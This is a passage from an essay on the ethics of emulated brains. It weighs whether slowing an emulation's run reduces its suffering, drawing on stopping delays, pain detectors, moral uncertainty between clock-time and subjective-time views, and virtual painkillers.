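Down to *s* = 0.01, each tenfold slowdown cuts the emulation's daily bill by about nine-tenths. At *s* = 0.001, computing and memory cost the same. Slowing the emulation further saves almost nothing and makes each simulated day much more expensive, so Hanson expects the slowest emulations to run at about this equal-cost speed, *s* = *m*/*c*.

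From estimates of the brain's computing and memory needs, he puts this speed between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. At that middle speed, one simulated second takes about 317 years, and an emulation that had run since the beginning of the universe would have lived for little more than a year. "At these rates, immortality looks a lot like dying", Grace writes. The emulation would never stop, but it would lose its friends and its influence over events just as if its operator had stored it.

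The same estimates suggest that storage would be cheap. If memory costs a ten-billionth as much as computing at human speed, 0.1 per cent of one day's computing cost would pay for about 27,000 years of storage. At the least favourable end of Hanson's range, it would pay for a little under three years.

Running an emulation very slowly while it is in pain also carries a risk that storing it avoids. On the clock-time view, if pain lasts through the waits, one simulated second of agony would amount to three centuries of agony at Hanson's middle estimate.

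## Slowing a run so that people can notice and stop suffering

An operator can store a suffering emulation only after somebody notices that it is suffering. Noticing takes clock time, and the emulation keeps running until then. The slower it runs, the less it experiences before anyone reacts. Even if a slow pain and a fast one are equally bad when they run their course, people have a better chance of cutting the slow one short.

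### How much happens before anyone reacts

Let *L* be the stopping delay, the number of wall-clock seconds from the start of the distress until the run halts. The machine produces *s* simulated seconds in each of them, so

simulated seconds of distress before the halt = *s* × *L*

For a delay of one minute, this gives:

| Speed factor *s* | Distress before the halt, in simulated time |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours) |
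| 1 | 60 seconds |
| 0.01 | 0.6 seconds |

On the clock-time view, slowing the run has no such advantage if pain lasts through the waits, because the one-minute delay then contains a minute of pain at any of these speeds.

A fast run may also end before anyone can stop it. A run of *D* simulated seconds takes *D*/*s* seconds by the clock, so it finishes before the reaction if

*D* / *s* < *L*, or *s* > *D* / *L*

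For an hour-long run and a person who needs one minute to react, the threshold is *s* = 60. At *s* = 100 the hour takes 36 seconds, so the run ends before the person can stop any of it. Slowing the run to *s* = 70 doesn't help, because the hour still takes only 51 seconds. At *s* = 30 it takes two minutes, so a halt after one minute prevents half of it.

In Bradley and Saad's story of Emma, one stage of her training puts her through about 10 million subjective years in just under two calendar years. A single copy would have to run at about 5 million times normal speed to do this. If she were in distress, a minute's delay in stopping the run would mean another nine and a half years of it. While an engineer slept for eight hours, Emma would live through more than 4,500 years.

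The company could instead divide the work among a thousand copies, each running at *s* = 5,000. Each copy would go through only three and a half days during the minute, but together they would go through nine and a half years. For *N* copies in distress, the total is *N* × *s* × *L*, so making up lost output with extra copies cancels the benefit of slowing here too, unless an alarm from one copy leads the company to halt the others before they become distressed.

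### From the first sign to the halt

Before a run stops, the distress has to show in the emulation's activity or behaviour, a program or an attentive person has to raise an alarm, somebody has to judge whether the alarm is genuine, and the operator has to halt the run. Inspecting the saved state doesn't add to this delay because it happens after the run has stopped.

Slowing a run means that less simulated time passes while people decide whether to stop it, but it doesn't shorten the simulated time before the emulation shows distress. Jones, Sustar and colleagues (2025), in *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila*, used a laser to activate fruit flies' abdominal neurons that detect harmful heat. On average, the flies sped up after 100 milliseconds and jumped after 480 milliseconds. An emulated fly would need the same amounts of simulated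 time, so an alarm triggered by a jump would come 0.48 simulated seconds after the neurons were activated, however slowly the emulation ran.

Write *d* for the simulated time that distress takes to show, and *R* for the wall-clock time that people and machines then take to halt the run. The stopping delay is *L* = *d*/*s* + *R*, so

*s* × *L* = *d* + *s* × *R*

If *d* is 0.48 seconds and *R* is a minute, the fly goes through about 60.5 simulated seconds of distress at *s* = 1 and 1.08 at *s* = 0.01. Slowing the run another hundredfold removes only about 0.6 seconds more, and further slowing can't bring the total below 0.48 seconds. The table above omits *d* because it fixes the whole delay at a minute.

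### Neural signs of pain

Zanichelli and colleagues review efforts to emulate roundworms, zebrafish larvae, fruit flies and mice. For flies and rodents, pain research already suggests what an alarm could monitor.

Jones and colleagues studied a type of heat-detecting neuron in the fly's abdomen, of which an adult has 30. These neurons respond to a probe at 40 °C, but not consistently to one at room temperature. Nearly half of their outgoing connections lead to ascending neurons, which carry signals up to the brain, compared with less than 30 per cent for the neurons that sense touch and leg position. Jones and colleagues identified 22 ascending neurons that receive more than a fifth of their input from the heat detectors. When they activated one group of ascending neurons, the flies jumped more, and when they activated another, the flies avoided the part of the arena where the activation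 occurred. An alarm for an emulated fly could monitor all 22 without electrodes, because their voltages are numbers in the computer's memory.

Activity in the heat detectors alone would be a poor signal, because it would set off the alarm even in a model with no brain. When Jones and colleagues activated the detectors in headless flies, the flies kicked and groomed the spot. The ascending neurons that make a fly avoid a place would be a better signal, since avoidance is one of the criteria researchers use for pain. Adult flies also meet two others, dedicated detectors and a pathway to the brain. But *nociception*, the detection of harmful stimuli, can occur without any bad feeling. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, a paper on ants, notes that signs like these make pain more likely but don't prove it. That may be enough for an alarm, because a mistaken halt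 does little harm.

*Cortical Pain Processing in the Rat Anterior Cingulate Cortex* describes a program that uses the firing of groups of neurons in two cortical areas to detect when a rat's pain starts. In one session with one rat, it succeeded in 24 of 32 trials in which a laser caused the pain. Pain-like episodes that arose without the laser changed the firing less and were harder to detect.

Failures of this kind can matter far more than speed. Take a distress that would last a simulated hour, and an alarm that catches three-quarters of such cases at once and never catches the rest. With a one-minute reaction, the average distress per case is

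0.75 × (*s* × 60) + 0.25 × 3,600 seconds

This comes to 945 seconds at *s* = 1 and about 900 at *s* = 0.01, so slowing the run a hundredfold removes less than 5 per cent of the distress. Improving the alarm until it catches 95 per cent of cases removes three-quarters of the distress without any slowing. The example is pessimistic, because a real alarm would get many chances to detect an hour-long pain. But it could miss a kind of distress it isn't designed to detect every time.

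Emma's training would produce many such cases. Bradley and Saad suggest that her owners could monitor her and keep her out of states that correspond to suffering in humans, but doubt this would work reliably, because she spends much of her training in states far outside the normal human range, which neuroscientists may be unable to interpret. They also consider disabling her "pain center" from the outset, but think this would probably impair her.

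### Behaviour and self-report

Other signals come from behaviour. *Deep Learning‐Based Quantification of Spontaneous Pain Behaviours in Mice* describes software that labels each frame of a video of mice as licking, flinching or neither. It reached 92 per cent balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for each label) on mice in pain from capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, and its results closely matched those of three expert observers. *Machine Learning-Guided Video Analysis Identifies Sound-Evoked Pain-Related Behaviors* (Seicol, Valles-Jane and colleagues, 2026) analyses the facial grimaces and body positions of mice listening to sounds. In flies, keeping close to the walls of an arena is a possible sign of a longer-lasting bad state. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* (Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues,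 2026) reports that flies generally do this more under unpleasant conditions and less under pleasant ones.

Such signs are useful only if the emulated brain controls the body. *The digital sphinx* (2026) describes a virtual fly that walked on a worm's wiring, using a separate artificial network that had learned to turn the worm's signals into leg movements. A network trained on videos of injured mice could likewise make a virtual mouse grimace, while one trained only on healthy mice might prevent it from ever grimacing.

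If pain is rare, most alarms will be false even when the detector is accurate. Suppose it catches 92 per cent of painful moments and goes off by mistake in 8 per cent of the others, and that one moment in a hundred is painful. Out of 10,000 moments, it will go off correctly 92 times and mistakenly 792 times. Slowing the run makes it easier for people to sort the real alarms from the false ones. If the detector checks the emulation once per simulated second, a simulated hour without pain produces about 288 false alarms. That is nearly five a minute at *s* = 1, more than one person can look into, but only about three an hour at *s* = 0.01.

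A human emulation could say that it was in pain, and this report might be better evidence than the measurements available for living people. *Brain-Computer Interface to Deliver Individualized Multisensory Intervention for Neuropathic Pain* describes a system that detects pain from electrical activity at the scalp and skin conductance. The system was over 82 per cent accurate for pain that the experimenters caused, but it performed less well in patients with pain from nerve damage. Skin conductance can also peak in the same way for a threat as for pain.

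The emulation could also have its own stop button. If it needs two simulated seconds to press the button, it suffers for those two simulated seconds whether *s* is 0.01 or 5 million, and nobody needs to watch. This protects a fast emulation much better than any human observer could. But panic might keep it from finding the button, and an owner who can reshape its values could train it never to press.

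Monitoring raises a moral problem of its own. Bradley and Saad count the constant surveillance of Emma's behaviour and thoughts among the wrongs her owners do her, since she usually doesn't know about it and hasn't agreed to it. An alarm that measures a few markers of pain and records nothing else would intrude much less.

### Automatic halts and scheduled pauses

A computer can also act on an alarm without waiting for a person. *Temporal pain processing in the primary somatosensory cortex and anterior cingulate cortex* describes a similar system for rodents. A program monitors the strength of certain electrical rhythms, including those between 30 and 50 cycles per second, in two areas of the cortex. When it detects pain, it stimulates a third area to relieve it. With an emulation, the program could halt the run instead. It would have to time the rhythms in simulated seconds, because at *s*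 = 0.01 one cycle of a 50-cycle-per-second rhythm takes two wall-clock seconds.

The operator can also make the run wait for an automatic check. For example, the computer could check for signs of distress after every simulated second and begin the next second only if it finds none. However fast the emulation runs, any distress the program recognises then lasts at most about one simulated second after it becomes detectable. A person still has to judge the alarm, but the emulation is halted in the meantime, so it doesn't suffer further even if the judgement takes a week.

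This method makes a run safer but interrupts it. The table compares it with the alternatives for one calm simulated hour. The comparison assumes that a person takes a minute to react or to inspect a halted run, that distress shows at once, and that nobody misses it. For the automatic halt, the table uses the 288 false alarms given earlier.

| Method | Longest distress before a halt, in simulated time | Wall-clock time for the hour |
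|---|---|---|
| Person watching at *s* = 1 | 60 seconds | 1 hour |
| Person watching at *s* = 0.01 | 0.6 seconds | 100 hours |
| Automatic check every simulated second, *s* = 1 | 1 second | 5 hours 48 minutes |
| Scheduled pause every ten simulated minutes, *s* = 1 | 10 minutes | 1 hour 6 minutes |

The automatic halt protects almost as well as the hundredfold slowdown and takes about a seventeenth of the time. Slowing is more useful when no program can recognise the distress but a person might, for instance because an emulation is behaving in a way nobody anticipated. An operator who doesn't fully trust the alarm can use both.

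With scheduled pauses, the operator stops the run at fixed intervals, without waiting for an alarm, and somebody looks for signs of distress. Distress that begins just after one inspection can continue until the next, so the interval in simulated time limits how long it can last before an inspection, whatever the speed of the run. An inspector can also miss pain that begins and ends between two pauses, unless it leaves a trace.

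Some pains leave a trace. *A positive feedback loop between sensory and octopaminergic neurons underlies nociceptive plasticity* (Boivin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeatedly activating the harm-detecting neurons of fly larvae made the larvae more likely to roll, their usual escape movement, and made them roll more intensely. The harm-detecting neurons also stayed more active. The change depends on octopamine, a chemical that adjusts how neurons respond. An inspector might find a similar change in the saved state of an emulated larva, but only if the model included octopamine and its effects.

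### Reading a saved state and running it

An inspector can read a saved state without running the emulated brain, so if pain requires activity, reading it causes no pain. But a saved state records a single instant, and most signs of pain take longer than that to appear. For example, a rhythm of 30 cycles per second can't be detected from one set of voltages.

The operator can solve much of this by keeping a running record of the recent past. One bit per neuron per update is enough to record which of the fly's 22 ascending neurons fired. Ten simulated seconds contain 100,000 updates of 0.1 milliseconds, so the record takes up about 275 kilobytes. An inspector could replay the fly's recent movements as video from a similar record of its virtual body.

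The inspector has to run the emulation to find out some things, such as whether a painkiller would help or whether a familiar voice would calm it when it is frightened. Twenty tests of 30 simulated seconds each add ten minutes of experience. Every test starts with whatever pain the saved state contains, so the inspection could cause more suffering than the halt prevented. It therefore makes sense to read the saved state first, and to remove the cause of the pain from the virtual surroundings before running anything.

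### What slow runs cost

At *s* = 0.01, a ten-minute trial takes 16 hours and 40 minutes, and the 50 painkiller trials take nearly five weeks if the laboratory runs them one after another. Slowing a run protects the emulation only if somebody watches throughout, so a tenfold slowdown needs ten times as many hours of watching. Nothing will happen during most of those hours.

Distress is also harder to see in a slowed emulation. A flinch that takes half a second in a living mouse takes 50 seconds at *s* = 0.01, and an observer might not recognise it as a flinch. The laboratory could record the movement and play it back at its natural speed, but the observer couldn't see the whole movement until it had ended.

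The delay would make some projects impractical. At *s* = 1, the stage of Emma's training that took two years would take 10 million years. Bradley and Saad think there may be no practical way to train an emulation like her without millions of subjective years in states that might involve suffering. If so, limiting emulations to *s* = 1 would in effect ban creating them this way. Bradley and Saad would probably not object, because they want developers to delay such systems until the ethical problems are resolved.

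Slowing also rules out some experiments. An emulation that steers a real robot at *s* = 0.01 has five milliseconds of brain time to respond to a stumble that lasts half a second, and in the fly model a spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach the next neuron. An experimenter can slow down a recorded sound to match the emulation, but not a living mouse that interacts with it. These experiments have to run at about real time, so automatic halts suit them better, provided that the robot can stop safely without its brain.

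### Runs that nobody watches

In September 2026, Google and its partners released a wiring map of the male fruit fly's central nervous system, with 166,000 neurons, which anyone could download for free. *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026) describes the hundreds of demonstrations that members of the public made with it that month, including a fly that lives on a computer's desktop and one connected to the video game *Super Mario 64*. Webb thinks it unlikely that the simulated fly can feel anything, but the experiments still left him with a "nagging feeling of wrongness".

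Mineault (2026) says firmly in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that these flies are not conscious. The map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find also don't form a complete loop from sensation to movement. The fly in his title plays a rhythm game, but its creator trained it heavily on one song and it barely uses what it sees. These programs are not much cause for worry themselves, but how easily they spread is more worrying, because a future emulation that could suffer might spread the same way, onto home computers with no alarm and nobody watching.

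Professional operators may watch a run closely and still not stop it. Emma's owners deliberately cause her stress, anxiety and fear when she has thoughts they don't want, so they would take an alarm only as a sign that the training was working. Bradley and Saad point out that such a company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, which is different from preventing suffering. For example, it could train Emma not to complain.

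The philosopher Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, asks what could protect emulations from people like this. He starts from Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which one party is vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish, only the other can provide it, and the other is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats this as the extreme case. A person is less vulnerable if the need is less important, if more people can meet it, or if rules limit their discretion. Emulations come close to the extreme, since anyone with access to their computer can erase, alter or secretly copy them. Small children depend on others to a similar degree, but only until they grow up.

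Chomanski compares creating an emulation to accepting a genie's offer. A man named Balthasar can give a frozen embryo a human life, but he will hold a remote control that can change the person's mood and intelligence or kill them. Accepting would be fine if everyone in Balthasar's world always acted justly, and clearly wrong if everyone were cruel. Most real people are neither, so Chomanski concludes that whether accepting is wrong depends on what institutions can make people do.

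The obvious measures are monitoring, punishment and licences for creators. Chomanski doubts that they would work well, because the officials would be as self-interested and ignorant as those they regulate. He finds little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect experimental subjects. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the species that laboratories use most. In Britain, according to *The Interests of Digital Minds*, every project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods needs a licence. That wording does not cover living flies or emulated mice.

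He prefers competition. Emulations that earned money could pay agencies to protect them and switch agencies if the service was poor, or choose among countries that wanted their taxes. The agencies would have a financial reason to look for mistreated emulations, since each would be a potential customer. This might help emulations that can already earn money, sign contracts and leave, but it would not help Emma, whose owners don't let her do any of these things. A heavily slowed emulation would also have little income to spend on protection.

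It wouldn't help animals either, as Chomanski recognises, and flies and mice are likely to be emulated first. For them he suggests letting other people sue on an emulation's behalf and keep part of the damages. He admits that this could give people a financial interest in abuse, and suggests that companies insuring the creators against lawsuits might help to limit it. Secret laboratories are a problem for any system. Chomanski expects that emulations will need many staff and a lot of equipment, which makes secrecy difficult, and that protection agencies might detect hidden ones by their energy use. Slowing could make them harder to detect, because a computer that is idle most of the time uses less power.

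All of these institutions react far more slowly than an engineer at a stop button. If a court takes 30 days to order a halt, an emulation in constant distress suffers for 30 days of simulated time at *s* = 1, about 82 years at *s* = 1,000, and 7 hours and 12 minutes at *s* = 0.01.

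## Choosing a speed when it is unknown which kind of time counts

Slowing a run gives alarms, engineers and courts a better chance to end an emulation's distress early. But if the clock-time view is right, slowing also worsens any distress they miss. An operator who doesn't know which view is right has to weigh the benefit in runs that someone stops against the possible harm in the rest.

### One calculation for both views

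The following calculation combines the two views, using invented numbers for illustration. It is not an established method. Let *p* be the probability the operator assigns to the clock-time view, and 1 − *p* the probability she assigns to the subjective-time view. Let *T* be the simulated length of the distress in seconds, *f* the share of wall-clock time during the run in which experience occurs, and *L* the stopping delay, as before. The intensity of the distress is steady.

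If nobody stops the run, the distress takes *T* simulated seconds and *T*/*s* seconds by the clock:

expected badness, unstopped = (1 − *p*)*T* + *p* *f* *T*/*s*

If somebody stops it after *L* seconds, the emulation has gone through *sL* simulated seconds:

expected badness, stopped = (1 − *p*)*sL* + *p* *f* *L*

Suppose that *p* is 0.2, pain fills the whole run (*f* = 1), the distress would last an hour, and stopping it takes a minute. At *s* = 0.1, a run that is not stopped comes to 0.8 × 3,600 + 0.2 × 36,000 = 10,080 seconds.

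| Speed factor *s* | Nobody stops the run | Somebody stops it after a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 10,080 | 16.8 |

Slowing prevents 43.2 units when somebody stops the run and adds 6,480 when nobody does, which is 150 times as much. If people are equally likely to catch the distress at both speeds, slowing is better on average only if they catch it in more than 150 of every 151 runs, or about 99.3 per cent.

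For other numbers, let *q* be the chance of catching the distress. Slowing from *s* = 1 to some lower speed pays if

*q* / (1 − *q*) > [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *f* *T* / (*s* *L*)

Slower runs require better detection. At *s* = 0.01, the required share rises to 99.93 per cent. At *s* = 0.1, it falls to about 96 per cent if the distress would end by itself after ten minutes, because a miss then causes less suffering.

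Real detectors perform far worse than this. The program that monitored a rat's brain detected three-quarters of the pains. At that detection rate, with a one-in-five credence in the clock-time view, slowing the run a hundredfold raises the average badness per case from 945 to about 18,700.

The operator's credence matters a great deal. For a slowdown to *s* = 0.1, the required shares are:

| Credence in the clock-time view, *p* | Share of cases that people must catch |
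|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37.5% |
| 0.01 | 85.8% |
| 0.1 | 98.5% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% |

At extremely low speeds, even a tiny credence in the clock-time view can dominate the decision. Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest economical emulations was one ten-billionth of human speed. An operator who gave the clock-time view one chance in a million would have to treat an unstopped pain at that speed as about 10,000 times as bad as the same pain at *s* = 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses the general problem that small probabilities of extreme stakes can dominate moral decisions implausibly. Some people will take the result as a reason to avoid very slow runs, and others as a sign that the method is flawed.

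### Published credences about animals

The closest published figures to *p* concern animals. In 2020 Schukraft estimated about a 70 per cent chance that species differ in their subjective experience of time in morally relevant ways. Mogensen later wrote that 10 to 30 per cent seemed more plausible to him, though he didn't consider his views on this very stable. His figure is lower because he doubts that differences in the rate of experience matter morally, not because he is more sceptical than Schukraft that the rate varies between species.

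Neither figure is a value of *p* or 1 − *p*. Both men assessed a two-part claim, that experience runs at different rates in different species and that the difference matters. Someone could reject it because she thinks a songbird's experience runs at the same rate as ours, which is no reason to accept the clock-time view.

The figures give a rough upper limit on the credence that variation in rates doesn't matter. Let *v* be the credence that rates vary and *m* the credence that the variation matters if it exists. For Schukraft, *v* × *m* is 0.7. Since *v* can't be more than 1, *m* is at least 0.7, which leaves at most 0.3 for the possibility that variation doesn't matter. For Mogensen, the same reasoning leaves at most 0.7 to 0.9. Mogensen also gives some credence to the idea that neither kind of time matters in itself, which the calculation above leaves out, so not all of that remainder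 belongs to the clock-time view. Species also differ in much more than speed, while a slow and a fast run of one emulation go through the same steps, so a person could reasonably hold different credences about the two cases.

### If slowing helps people notice

Slowing may make distress easier to catch, a benefit that the 99.3 per cent threshold leaves out. The detector that gave nearly five false alarms a minute at *s* = 1 would give about one every two minutes at *s* = 0.1, which leaves time to look into each.

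With *p* = 0.2 and the other numbers as before, a slowdown to *s* = 0.1 pays if detection improves at least this much:

| Share caught at *s* = 1 | Share that people must catch at *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 82.0% |
| 75% | 90.8% |
| 95% | 97.8% |

So slowing makes most sense where detection at full speed is poor and the extra time would improve it greatly.

Slowing a very fast run is much easier to justify. At *s* = 100, an hour of distress is over in 36 seconds, before anyone can react, and its expected badness is 0.8 × 3,600 + 0.2 × 36 = 2,887. Slowing the run to *s* = 1 raises the unstopped figure to 3,600 but gives people a chance to stop the run and reduce the figure to 60. Slowing lowers expected badness if they catch more than about one case in five. The clock-time penalty is proportional to 1/*s*, so slowing from 100 to 1 adds 713 units, while slowing from 1 to 0.1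 adds 6,480.

### If pain stops during the waits

The penalty also depends on *f*. Under what Mogensen calls a "sample and hold" principle, an emulation's pain lasts through idle waits, so *f* stays at 1 no matter how the operator slows the run.

Suppose instead that pain stops whenever the processor is idle, and that the machine is busy the whole time at *s* = 1. Slowing the run to *s* = 0.1 by adding idle waits then reduces *f* to 0.1. If nobody stops the run, the expected badness is 3,600, the same as at full speed. If somebody does stop it, the expected badness is 6, compared with 60 at full speed. Slowing is therefore better if there is any chance of catching the distress.

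An operator who isn't sure whether pain stops during the gaps can use an average value of *f*, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the average is 0.55 and people must catch the distress in 98.5 per cent of runs, hardly less than before. Even if she is 90 per cent sure that pain stops, they must catch it in about 92 per cent. She can ignore the penalty only if she is almost certain that pain stops.

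Given this uncertainty, it is better to slow an emulation by running it in full-speed bursts with idle waits between them than by stretching the processing itself to the same average speed. On the clock-time view, the bursts are never worse, and they are much better if pain stops during the waits.

### Agreeing on a unit

All these results depend on the assumption that a pain at *s* = 1 is equally bad on both views. This assumption allows simulated seconds, which matter on one view, to be added to clock seconds, which matter on the other, as though they were the same unit. The slow pain is then ten times as bad on the clock-time view as on the subjective-time view.

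But one could equally suppose that the two views agree about a pain at *s* = 0.1. An hour of simulated pain at that speed would then count as 3,600 on both views, and the same pain at *s* = 1 would count as only 360 on the clock-time view. This doesn't change the clock-time view, which still implies that the slow run is ten times worse than the fast one. The table shows the average badness per run if *p* is 0.2 and people catch the distress in 95 per cent of runs.

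| Speed at which the two views agree | Run at *s* = 1 | Run at *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| *s* = 1 | 237 | 520 |
| *s* = 0.1 | 194 | 186 |

Slowing more than doubles the expected badness with the first unit and slightly reduces it with the second. The operator's beliefs about the alarm, the emulation and the two views are the same in both rows.

Tomasik gives a simpler example of this problem in *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on his website Reducing Suffering. Two elephants and a human are about to suffer, and you can help either the elephants or the human. You think it equally likely that all individuals count the same and that they count in proportion to their number of neurons. On the second view, an elephant counts a quarter as much as a human, according to an outdated figure that Tomasik keeps for simplicity. If helping the human is worth 1 on both views,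 helping the elephants is worth 2 or ½, an average of 1.25, so you should help the elephants. But if helping the elephants is worth 1 on both views, helping the human is worth ½ or 2, which also averages 1.25, so you should help the human.

Tomasik thinks that an average is fine when the uncertainty is factual, for instance about how many neurons fire in an elephant's brain, because a single scale of value applies throughout. He rejects it when the uncertainty is about what matters, because each moral view comes with its own scale and nothing fixes the exchange rate between them. By this test an operator may average over *f*, since whether pain continues during a wait is a question of fact, but not over *p*. (If the dispute about speed were really about how much experience a slow run contains, as Stafforini's talk of density suggests, *p* would be factual too.)

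There is a decent case for making the views agree at *s* = 1. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* argues for using human welfare as the fixed unit when comparing humans with animals or artificial systems, because we understand the value of welfare through our own experiences, which we value directly. Those experiences all take place at *s* = 1. Either view has to account for how bad a toothache is for us, and the two differ only in how they extend that judgement to other speeds.

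However, an emulation that had always lived at *s* = 0.1 could make the same argument from its own toothaches, taking *s* = 0.1 as its unit. It might then recommend slowing a run that we would leave at full speed, even if it agreed with us about every fact and about how much credence to give each view.

### How philosophers compare moral views

The calculation above is a case of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls maximising expected choiceworthiness, which means choosing the option with the strongest moral reasons in its favour, averaged over the theories one finds credible. The average requires a way to compare the strength of reasons across theories, which moral philosophers call the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. This is hard for a utilitarian theory and one that absolutely forbids killing, because there is no obvious way to tell whether four extra deaths are worse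 on the first than one killing is on the second.

One proposal is to compare theories using the values they share. If one theory values only welfare and another values welfare and beauty, it is natural to suppose that a unit of welfare is worth the same on both, and to measure beauty against it. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* defends a modest version that compares only theories with strong enough principles in common. The main objection to this approach is that it covers few pairs of theories. But it suits the two views about time unusually well, since they can agree about everything that happens to biological humans, and this supports choosing *s* = 1.

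Another proposal is that there is a single universal scale of moral reasons, on which every theory places actions. "Slow pains are ten times worse than we thought" and "fast pains are a tenth as bad as we thought" would then be different theories, and an operator should divide her credence between them. Critics ask what could count as evidence for one over the other, since both rank every possible run in the same order.

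Statistical proposals instead give each theory influence in proportion to its probability. Ted Lockhart suggested treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large on every theory. This works badly here. Suppose people catch the distress in only one run in a hundred. On the subjective-time view, slowing to *s* = 0.1 saves about half a second of distress on average, and on the clock-time view it adds nearly nine hours. Lockhart's rule treats these gaps as equal, so the operator follows the subjective-time view, which has 80 per cent of the credence, and slows the run. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose equalising the variance of each theory's values over all possible options. That avoids judging each choice in isolation, but the operator would need to decide what "all possible options" includes.

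Some philosophers avoid comparing stakes across theories. An operator could follow only the theory she finds most probable, which at *p* = 0.2 means acting as if the clock-time view were certainly false. This seems reckless when the less probable theory has far more at stake. Which theory is most probable also depends on how finely she divides them, since supporters of the clock-time view may disagree about gaps, and supporters of the subjective-time view about whether to count updates, frames or something else. Other philosophers hold that what we ought to do depends on which moral principles are true, not on how likely we think they are. That may be correct, but it doesn't tell an operator who is unsure of those principles what speed to set.

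Tomasik prefers to imagine a moral parliament, in which factions representing the different views bargain. The factions could agree on a speed fairly easily in two cases. If nobody is going to watch a run, the subjective-time faction doesn't care how fast it goes, so it can accept the fast run the clock-time faction wants. If people are watching closely and almost always catch distress, the clock-time faction gives up little by accepting a slower run. Neither concession requires a common unit, but the factions would need one, or some rule for bargaining, for cases in between.

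### Virtual painkillers

An operator can avoid the problem by reducing the pain itself. Sandberg told Live Science that we should take a "better safe than sorry" approach to emulated animals, which might mean giving them virtual painkillers or leaving pain systems out of the simulation. This approach clearly favours less pain, though it doesn't determine which speed is safer. If a virtual painkiller halves the intensity of an emulation's pain, it halves every figure in the calculation, whatever the unit or the values of *p*, *f* and *s*.

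Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* quotes Sandberg's view that virtual painkillers could be far better than real ones, because "You literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain." In a model like the fly's, the operator could set the strengths of the chosen connections to zero before a painful procedure and restore them afterwards. A real drug has to travel through the body, so it takes time to work and affects other organs.

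The anthropology blog CASTAC describes a similar proposal by bioengineers for living animals, the "Pain-Free Mouse". A small molecule such as an antibiotic would switch on a mechanism that suppresses the genes for acute and chronic pain. Researchers would usually turn it on when the mouse had to undergo a painful procedure or when they killed it. The project is aimed at animals like OncoMouse, a patented line bred to grow tumours. Tumour pain can last for much of such an animal's life, so suppressing pain only during procedures would leave most of the tumour pain in place.

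The operator of an emulation has to decide where to interrupt the signals. If she silences a fly's heat detectors, the fly will also lose its reflexes to heat. If she silences only the ascending neurons that carry the signal to the brain, the fly should still kick and groom the affected spot, since even headless flies do. An experiment on those reflexes could then continue. In a mouse or a human, pain also arises from activity within the brain, so cutting the incoming signals might not be enough, and cutting more would change more of the behaviour the laboratory wants to study.

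The drawback is greatest when the experiment is about pain. The table compares several measures for one hour of steady pain that nobody stops. As before, both views give the same values at *s* = 1.

| Measure | Subjective-time view | Clock-time view | Cost to a study of pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure, *s* = 1 | 3,600 | 3,600 | None |
| Slowing to *s* = 0.1 | 3,600 | 36,000 | The hour takes ten hours |
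| Speeding up to *s* = 10 | 3,600 | 360 | Only six minutes in which to notice a problem |
| Cap of ten simulated minutes | 600 | 600 | No data on the other fifty |
| Painkiller that removes 90% of the pain | 360 | 360 | Results apply only to mild pain |
| Leaving out all pain | 0 | 0 | Nothing left to study |

A study of vision or navigation might lose almost nothing by leaving out pain, but researchers couldn't use a brain emulation without pain to study how an injured mouse learns to protect its paw. Even outside pain research, the laboratory would need to check that the altered brain still behaved like the original in the respects it was measuring.

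Pain isn't the only kind of suffering, either, although Ars Technica points out that the proposal assumes it is. The article lists a monotonous environment among the other hazards that Sandberg considers. He also raises the possibility that software could experience something worse than suffering, which a designer who knew only animal pain pathways would have no reason to look for. An emulation without pain signals could still be bored, frightened or lonely, and the operator would again have to choose a speed for that distress.

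In some pain research, a laboratory could shorten the pain with a virtual painkiller. If each of the 50 painkiller trials needs the emulation in pain only for the last two of its ten minutes, blocking the pain until then reduces the total from 500 simulated minutes to 100. If the speed stays the same, this is a reduction of four fifths whichever kind of time counts. But a brain that has just begun to hurt may respond to a drug differently from one that has hurt for eight minutes. The laboratory would have to run some trials with the full ten minutes of pain to find out whether blocking it changes the results.
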